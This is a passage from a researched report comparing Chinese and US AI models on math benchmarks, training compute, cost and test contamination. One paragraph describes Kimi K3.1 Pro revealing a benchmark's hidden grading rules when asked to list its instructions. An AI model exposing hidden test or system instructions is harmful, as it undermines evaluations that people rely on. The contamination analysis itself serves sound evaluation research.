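The length of the tasks it could finish suggests a longer lag. In METR's tests, it completed hour-long tasks only about half the time. A reader's comment under the 2026 article *How far behind are open models* says it could handle only 15-minute tasks at an 80% success rate, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model more than eight months older. A model that can make hundreds of tool calls may therefore still be unreliable at finishing long tasks.

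DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, concedes that the model was still inferior to frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro at complex tasks. According to Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us*, the company also warned that closed models were showing "substantially stronger advantages on increasingly complex tasks". These admissions are more persuasive than the company's claims of parity because a developer has little reason to exaggerate its rivals' lead.

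### FrontierMath

Contest problems test only one kind of mathematics, and by the end of 2025 the best models could solve nearly all the ones they were tested on. They solved a smaller share of FrontierMath, which then had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, nearly all unpublished. Models could run Python code while they worked, and a program checked their final answers.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 (standard error three points) and 19% on Tier 4 (standard error six points). Grok 4 had scored 2% on Tier 4 in July. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing, solved six of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

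The evidence on Chinese models from 2025 is less precise. To keep the problems private, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers. The model did as well there on public benchmarks as on DeepSeek's own service, but requests often failed, so Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and repeated failed requests until they worked. With 100 problems, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way for a score of 20% and about ten for a score of 40%, so the test can detect only large gaps between models.

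Two later sources suggest that Chinese models lagged more in research-level mathematics than in contests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones across eight private benchmarks, including both parts of FrontierMath. The results were basically the same for Chinese open models alone. However, some of the benchmarks test subjects other than mathematics, so the estimate does not show the lag on FrontierMath alone. In 2026, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, which The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* described as far behind the best Western models.

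In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the test's original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A wrong answer key or a faulty question can lower any model's score, so the 2025 percentages are unreliable measures of how much mathematics a model could do. They are also not directly comparable with scores on the corrected test.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

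The International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs, which are harder to grade than numerical answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems. In November, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model specialized in proofs, which also reached a gold-medal score. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, noted that closed models from the two US companies had previously dominated this area.

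Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to check proofs, a task DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. They collected 17,503 problems and had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for mostly sound or 0 for fatally flawed. The closer the model's score was to the mathematicians' score, the higher its reward.

This still let the checker give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and made its verdict part of the checker's reward. The second model's average quality rating for the checker's reports on a set of test proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

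They then trained a model to write proofs and to assess its own work. If it kept to the required format, its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the self-assessment describes the flaws fully and accurately, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. This scoring rewards the model for finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

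DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO problems, earning 83.3% of the points, but it needed a great deal of computing to do so. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each further round, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its checks and wrote a revised proof for every pair. This produced 512 new proofs a round for up to 16 rounds, or as many as 8,192 revised proofs per problem.

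The grading also differed: DeepSeek had mathematical experts assess the highest-scoring proofs for its own paper, while Google DeepMind described its gold-medal standard as official in its announcement. DeepSeek's result also came months after the contest. The result is good evidence that a Chinese model could write Olympiad proofs by November 2025, but not that it would have matched the US systems under the same conditions in July.

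A gold-level score also depends on the search procedure used with a model. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports reaching that score by having existing models check and refine their solutions, without a model built specially for proofs.

Shao and colleagues compared single attempts, without the long search, on 91 problems of their own. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's own checking model judged the answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2, unlike the US models, had been trained to get high scores from that checker. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model was best.

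The human-graded results on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems developed at Google DeepMind, are better evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the 30 basic problems and was competitive with it on the 30 advanced ones. But DeepSeek's experts graded only their own company's model and took the other scores from an earlier paper. Shao and colleagues also say that the hardest IMO-level problems remained difficult for DeepSeekMath-V2.

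### Why were the results uneven?

One explanation is that developers can easily train models on questions whose answers a program can check. Good evidence supports this explanation for the high scores in mathematics. R1's training consisted largely of such questions, and Shao and colleagues credit rewards for correct final answers with taking models from poor to near-perfect scores on contests like the AIME within a year. DeepSeekMath-V2 also supports it, since DeepSeek's models became good at proofs once the company had a way to check proofs automatically.

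However, US companies could use the same kind of training. Answers that are easy to check help explain why everyone's scores bunched near the top of these contests, but not why Chinese companies gained more from it. They may have put more of their effort into these kinds of task.

A program can check a software repair by running the project's tests, so checking doesn't explain the weaker results in software either. The results are weaker because software engineering requires more for practice. A model can practice mathematics with only a list of problems and answers, but for software engineering it needs a working copy of each project, tools that respond to its actions, and enough time to take many steps before it earns any reward.

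DeepSeek's experience fits this second explanation. R1 had little practice on agentic tasks and did badly at them. DeepSeek then generated large numbers of these tasks to train V3.2, and reports that this significantly improved the model's use of tools. DeepSeek's SWE-bench scores also rose rapidly between January and August, which suggests that the early models lacked practice more than some deeper ability.

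It is less certain that cost was the obstacle. Building and running thousands of such practice environments takes more engineering and computing than collecting exam questions, so a company with less money would plausibly have fewer of them. This is an inference from how the training works, not from evidence of what Chinese companies spent. DeepSeek's ability to generate its own tasks suggests that the obstacle could be at least partly overcome.

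*DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute, and says that doing better on complex tasks will require improving the base model as well as the later training. Limits in the base model could explain why weaknesses persist after a developer adds more agentic practice, as they did in CAISI's 2026 results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*How far behind are open models* speculates that the gap may be even larger in everyday work than on private tests, because large US companies have more business customers, learn more from real use and concentrate less on benchmarks. A blog review, *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, likewise judged V3.2 strongest in mathematics and worse in practice than its benchmark scores implied. But the reviewer's request for practical experiences drew almost no replies, so that judgment is based on very few users.

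## Did Chinese developers get the same results for less money and computing?

Chinese developers trained some of their best models of 2025 with much less computing than several US companies used for models of similar ability. But the best-known figure, $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, covers only a single training run and excludes the other costs of developing the model. Chinese models were sometimes cheaper to use than comparable US ones and sometimes more expensive.

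"Efficient" can refer to any of four costs:

- The cost of the final training run covers only the computing that produced the released model.
- The total development cost also includes experiments, failed runs, data, salaries and idle chips.
- The price per token is what customers pay for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model reads or writes.
- The cost per solved task also depends on how many tokens the model needs and how often it succeeds.

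Whether a model is cheap depends on how cost is measured. For example, a model with a low price per token can be expensive to use if it uses many tokens to reason.

### The training runs of V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made to comply with the US export rules of 2022. One GPU-hour is one of these chips running for one hour. The V3 figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the R1 figures come from the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The supplement to the Nature article also gives the training cost.

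| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 in total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Added for R1 in total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

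DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in its main run. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, which works out to about 54 days in total on 2,048 GPUs. The $2 price per GPU-hour is an assumed rental rate, and at $3, the total for V3 would be $8.4 million. R1 added 5% to the cost of V3, because reinforcement learning started from a finished model. At $2 per GPU-hour, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million.

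The number of GPU-hours is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found that the reported run would have needed about 23% of the chips' theoretical speed, assuming a common version of the H800. DeepSeek's hardware could therefore have done the work in the reported time. But Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

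R1's cost was not public for months. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a January 2025 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek had left it out because it would reveal more chips than the company had implied. The figures DeepSeek later published don't support this. The company reported training R1 and R1-Zero on 512 GPUs each, a quarter of the number in V3's cluster.

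### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledged in a correction that the misunderstanding arose mainly among the public.

These experiments can be expensive. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing just one part of V3, its method of compressing attention memory. DeepSeek also trained V3 on solutions from an early model in the R1 family. If training that model took anything like the 101,000 GPU-hours that R1-Zero needed, it can't be included in V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1's $294,000 cost also leaves out preliminary tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older chips.

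In September 2026, three US security agencies claimed that the $5.6 million also excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation, or training on the outputs of US models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". If the agencies are right, the GPU-hours figure could still be accurate, but US companies would have paid for part of V3's abilities.

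Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are hundreds of times higher than the cost of the run. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800, and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. These figures come from SemiAnalysis's research, not DeepSeek's accounts, and High-Flyer also used the chips for trading. Amodei estimated that the 50,000 chips cost around $1 billion, but he relied on the same reported number of chips, so his figure doesn't independently confirm the others.

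Nobody outside DeepSeek can calculate how much of this spending to count toward V3. The servers last for years and support many projects, so counting all $1.6 billion would be as misleading as counting only the final run. Accounts from other Chinese companies offer a rough guide. When MiniMax and Z.ai prepared to go public, they disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development. Epoch AI compared this spending with estimates for their final training runs and found that the runs made up less than half of it. If the same was true of DeepSeek, the computing behind V3 cost more than $11 million, not including salaries and data.

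The popular comparison of DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions spent by US companies therefore sets one training run against entire company budgets. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, perhaps four to seven times V3's figure. Some Chinese companies did have far smaller budgets, though. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

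### How V3 saved computing

V3's largest saving in training came from its mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the model into many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Nearly every layer of V3 has 257 experts, one of which processes every token. For each token, a router scores the other 256 and selects the eight that score highest, and the layer combines the experts' outputs. V3 therefore uses only about 5.5% of its parameters for each token.

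Meta's Llama 3.1-405B uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Epoch AI estimates that Llama also took about 11 times as much compute to train, and the difference in parameters accounts for nearly all of that gap. Yet V3's base model scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests, including MATH (61.6% against 49.0%) and HumanEval (65.2% against 54.9%).

One difficulty with this design is that if the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router after every training step, making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be selected and underused ones slightly more likely.

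The other problem is that tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts, and the H800 has slower connections than the H100. In V3, communication would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote software that ran the communication and calculations at the same time.

Compressed attention memory mainly makes the model cheaper to use. Attention relates each token to earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, a model stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs. At two bytes per number, the memory for a 10,000-token answer shrinks from about 40 gigabytes to 0.7. Patel and colleagues give a smaller saving, about 93%, but even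 that lets the same chips serve many more users. The saving matters most for reasoning models because their answers are long.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This saves memory and, in theory, doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a small range, so a few extreme values can spoil the precision of all the others. DeepSeek reduced this problem by scaling the numbers in small groups and adding up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

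Not all of these savings gave DeepSeek an advantage over US companies. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading US developers had already used 8-bit training for some time, but that the attention method was a real innovation. US companies publish little about their methods, so outsiders can't tell how many of DeepSeek's other techniques those companies already had.

### Training compute for the same ability

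Comparisons of training compute are not affected by differences in what developers pay to buy or rent chips. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", from most to least certain. The table uses the earlier version of Epoch AI's ability scores.

| Model | Country | Released in 2025 | Compute (10^24 calculations) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
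| Grok 3 | US | February | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February | 33 | Likely | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | August | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August | 3.6 | Confident | 138.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |

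Comparisons of models from early 2025 suggest that Chinese developers needed far less compute to get similar results. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 for about the same score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used eight times as much as R1 and scored 2.3 points higher, a difference within the margin of error.

But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched R1 with only slightly more compute, so a US company could also train efficiently when it wanted a small model. OpenAI released it six and a half months after R1, but V3.1 came out in the same month as gpt-oss-120b and reached about the same level with a quarter less compute. Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Kimi K2 Thinking scored more than five points higher than gpt-oss-120b on similar compute. Their 90% intervals overlap slightly with gpt-oss-120b's, and their compute estimates are less certain, but the results suggest that the best Chinese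 developers were at least as efficient as OpenAI at this scale.

These figures leave out the cost of any other models used in the training. OpenAI could have used its larger models to train gpt-oss-120b, and Chinese developers may have used outputs from US models.

The most advanced models also tend to look inefficient, because each further gain in ability takes much more compute. GPT-5 used perhaps 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b and scored ten points higher. No Chinese model in the table reached GPT-5's score, so the comparison can't show how much compute a Chinese company would have needed to match it in August 2025.

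### Was V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, so a company that gets there later should pay less even if it is no more efficient. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer eight months behind can expect to pay about 40% as much as the leader did.

In January 2025, Amodei used this trend to argue that V3 was not unusual. He guessed that training costs were falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have become three to four times cheaper to train. He considered V3 worse than those models, which he thought accounted for another twofold difference in cost. By his estimate, V3 could therefore cost about eight times less to train than US models from a year earlier and still be on trend.

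Published estimates support the first step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an improvement of about 3 times a year from better algorithms and 1.3 times from cheaper hardware, or a combined 3.9 times. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Ho, which found 2.83 times a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times. In a 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues also tried the more direct method of looking for later models that reached the same ability with less compute. They got results from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about ten, and called the method quite unreliable.

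The other steps are weaker. By Amodei's own account, V3 was only seven to ten months newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a full year. Each rate of progress predicts the following saving over that time:

| Reduction in compute per year | Expected saving after 7 to 10 months |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 1.9 to 2.5 times |
| 6 times | 2.8 to 4.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.8 to 6.8 times |

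Epoch AI estimates the actual difference at eight times, with 27 × 10^24 calculations to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^24 to train V3. If the two models were equally good, V3 beat even the fastest trend in the table. If V3 was worse by Amodei's factor of two, only a fourfold reduction is left to explain, which is within the two faster trends.

The ECI doesn't support that factor of two, since it puts V3 about three points above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There is better support for Amodei's view that Claude was much stronger in software. In DeepSeek's own tests, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified and V3 solved 42.0%. V3 was far ahead in competition mathematics, scoring 39.2% on the 2024 AIME against Claude's 16.0%.

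V3 was therefore probably cheaper than the trend predicted, though not by the enormous factor the headlines suggested. It cost about a seventh to a quarter as much as Claude, when the trend predicted a third to a half. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Amodei gave only a vague cost and Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Claude speculative.

V3 compares even better with Llama 3.1-405B, which it outperformed five months later with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* nevertheless treats this as an example of ordinary progress. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.6 in five months. But Llama used all its parameters for every token, so it was probably not the most efficient model that US companies could have built in 2024.

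The trend may not apply equally to every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as compute grows. A company training at a smaller scale might therefore benefit less than average, which would make V3's efficiency more impressive.

### Prices and the cost of solving a task

A low price doesn't prove a model is cheap to run. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling access to R1 at cost to win customers. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month earlier. It beat R1 on the only three results Google had published.

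The cost of an answer also depends on its length, because users pay for every token of a model's reasoning. The mathematics solutions that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, compared with 1,400 for general requests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 sometimes reasoned too much about simple questions.

CAISI compared the cost of using US and Chinese models in both of its DeepSeek evaluations. In September 2025, NIST reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek-V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. NIST didn't name the US model in its summary or explain why CAISI chose it. It was most likely GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss, because the other two US models in the evaluation were large flagships. NIST concluded that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable US models, which is a broad claim to base on one US model.

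CAISI was more open about its method in 2026. To find a comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, which had an ability rating of 749, compared with 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

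These were the developers' prices per million tokens:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text that the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text that it has already processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text that it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges 23% less for the text its model writes, but longer answers can cancel this out. Suppose that a question has 1,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 mini writes 10,000 tokens to solve it, at a cost of 4.6 cents. The cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on how much it writes:

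| Tokens written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cost | Compared with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.7 cents | 20% cheaper |
| 12,600 | 4.6 cents | About the same |
| 18,000 | 6.4 cents | 41% more expensive |

The price of text the model has already processed matters more on agentic tasks, because an agent repeatedly rereads its earlier steps. DeepSeek charges about a fifth of what OpenAI does for this text, so V4 Pro can be cheaper on a long task even if it writes more.

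CAISI's way of choosing the US model could have affected the result, because it excluded models with a high price per token, including any whose short answers might have made them cheaper per solved task. CAISI also counted costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. That probably made little difference, because the two models' success rates were within seven percentage points of each other on all seven benchmarks.

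The savings look larger when the alternative is a top US model. Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 handled around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US ones. A business could try the Chinese model first and use the US model only for the remaining quarter. This would cost about 45% as much as using the US model for everything, provided the business noticed every failure and the remaining tasks cost no more than the others.

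## How much could leaked test questions have raised the scores?

Leaked questions may have raised many models' scores on the 2024 AIME by ten points or more. On two contests held after DeepSeek-R1 came out, R1 no longer tied with o1 but stayed fairly close. US models had seen test questions too, though, and nobody has measured how much more leaks helped one country's models than the other's well enough to correct the estimated lag.

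### How test questions get into training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, or close copies of them. It can make a score reflect memory instead of ability, and it is often unintentional.

- **Copied pages:** Developers collect training text from the web, where copies of many benchmarks are posted with their solutions. SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects, so a model can learn a repair from the project itself without ever seeing the benchmark.
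- **Rewording and translation:** A developer can delete pages that share long runs of words with a test. A reworded or translated question gets past such a filter but can still teach the answer.
- **Synthetic data:** Developers also have models write practice problems. If they supply test questions as examples, the new problems may be close variants of them.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) also include a less direct form of contamination, in which a developer uses a test to choose between versions of a model. DeepSeek risked this with the AIME when it developed R1.

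*Gaperon* (2025) reports the effect of deliberately training its English-French models further on leaked test questions. Their benchmark scores rose to the level of leading models, but not far above it. Scores also rose on some tests that had been left out of the leaked data, in one case by 17 points, so good results on other tests don't prove that a model's training data was clean.

### When do leaks bias the lag?

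Leaks bias the comparison between two countries only if they raise one side's scores more than the other's:

measured US lead = true US lead + US gain from leaks − Chinese gain from leaks

If leaks add five points to both scores, the lead is unchanged. However, equal access to leaked questions doesn't mean equal gains, because a weaker model has more to gain from knowing the answers. Suppose that two models have memorized the same 30% of a test and get all of those questions right:

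| | US model | Chinese model | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without leaks | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Score with leaks | 93% | 79% | 14 points |

The US model gains three points and the Chinese model gains nine. So widespread leaks can make the trailing country look closer to the leader than it is, even if its developers had no more access to the questions than anyone else.

### Completing a truncated question

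One way to detect memorization is to show a model the start of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which doesn't mention 2^24, Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word and gave the right answer, 7, while Llama produced a different question.

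The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than all three models, so they serve as a check on the method. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have completed some of these too. The cut has to come early because models can sometimes guess the ending once they have seen most of a question. When shown 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17% of them and Llama completed 10%, although neither could have memorized them.

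Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen could probably have solved many of those problems without having memorized them, so this result doesn't show that memory accounts for half of its score.

Some researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 scores rose even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random, while Llama's hardly changed. Wu and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that Qwen was so good at mathematics that any training helped. They generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained both models on some of them. Qwen improved steadily when the rewards were correct, but did not improve reliably when they were random.

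They trace the effect to the clip function in GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.85 could rise to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the limit never stops the increase. A word at 0.5 can only move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it up and down about equally. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already gave a high probability, which on MATH-500 included memorized answers.

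Memory explains only part of Qwen's ability, though. On the new arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards improved Qwen's performance beyond the best of its 16 original attempts, but Llama's did not improve that much.

This study is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500 questions, but weaker evidence about whether Chinese models matched US ones, because it focuses on small models that did not rival o1. Wu and colleagues report similar memorization in Qwen3, but they did not run the test on DeepSeek's models.

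### Letting a model write past its answer

A related method gives a model a few solved examples and a test question, then lets it keep writing after it has answered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applied this to four Chinese base models, meaning models trained only to predict text, on 20 benchmarks. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the official answers. Baidu's model reproduced a typo from HumanEval. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full with its official answer.

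| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

After the correction, Baidu's model drops from first place to last. The correction is too harsh in that a model might have solved a leaked question without having seen it, but it is also too lenient because it misses reworded and translated copies. The study tested no US models, and its four models are from 2026, so the results don't show what happened in 2025. They do show that contamination differs greatly between Chinese companies, so a single correction for all Chinese models would make no sense.

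### Changing the question

Researchers can also change a question so that the memorized answer is wrong. In the MATH-500 example, changing 2^24 to 2^36 changes the answer from 7 to 8. A model that works out the answer should have little extra trouble, while one that relies on the memorized answer will still give 7.

MaxxBench applies the same idea to software by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may overstate the effect of memorization because the changed tasks could be harder. They also can't show a difference between Chinese and US models, because the comparison included no US models.

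Kimi K3.1 Pro also showed more direct signs of a leak. One task asked for a four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. In normal attempts at 63 tasks, its output included apparent hidden rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

### Older and newer contests

Comparing a model's results on questions published before and after its release is more useful for judging R1, because it also works on closed models such as o1. Balunovic and colleagues tested more than 50 models on 2025 mathematics contests, giving each model four attempts at each problem. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of two contests, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

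The 2025 exams might have been harder than the 2024 ones, so the comparison used human results as a reference. If the score needed to reach the top 1% of contestants was five points lower in 2025, an uncontaminated model's score should also fall by about five points. On the 2024 AIME, many models scored higher than the human results predicted, often by 10% to 20%. The largest difference was about 40%, for Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

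R1 and o1 both came out before the 2025 contests, which took place in February:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.2% | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 33.3% | 18.3% |

*AIME 2024 scores are those in DeepSeek's paper. The 2025 scores are from MathArena, which ran o1 at its medium setting.*

R1 tied with o1 on the 2024 AIME but solved 3.5 fewer problems out of 30 on the 2025 exam and two fewer on HMMT. Each 2025 score is uncertain by seven to nine points, so the HMMT result in particular could be due to luck. But o1 was ahead on both, and it also led in DeepSeek's own test on a 2025 AIME paper.

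The size of these leads fits R1's three-point deficit on the ECI. Given R1's scores, the ECI formula predicts that o1 would score 75% to 81% on AIME 2025 and 48% to 57% on HMMT, depending on the slope. o1 actually scored 81.7% and 48.3%. R1 was therefore slightly behind o1 on fresh questions.

Even new contests can include problems that resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found eight such problems among the 30 AIME problems from 2025, and one in HMMT. Most were easy and hardly affected the results.

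For the models that followed R1, questions from the 2025 contests could have been in the training data. All six models in the next table came out after the AIME and HMMT. Brown University runs the BRUMO contest, and Carnegie Mellon runs CMIMC.

| Model | Country | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 95.0% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| o3 | US | 89.2% | 77.5% | 95.8% | 78.8% |
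| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 87.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | China | 93.3% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 89.2% | 76.7% | 92.5% | 69.4% |

R1-0528 was within a point of o3 on the AIME and HMMT but nine points behind on CMIMC. The AIME is the best-known of these contests, so leaks could explain part of that pattern. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than R1-0528 on CMIMC, which suggests the contest was harder or tested different skills.

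### Proofs on the US and international olympiads

The USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for full proofs, so remembering the final answer is not enough. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the six 2025 problems within hours of the problems' release, and added newer models later. Each model made four attempts at every problem, and two expert judges graded each proof out of seven points. MathArena later used similar grading for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but let each model choose the best of 32 proofs.

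| Model | Country | US olympiad, out of 42 | IMO, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 2.0 | Not tested |
| QwQ | China | 1.2 | Not tested |
| Grok 3 | US | 2.0 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | US | 1.8 | Not tested |
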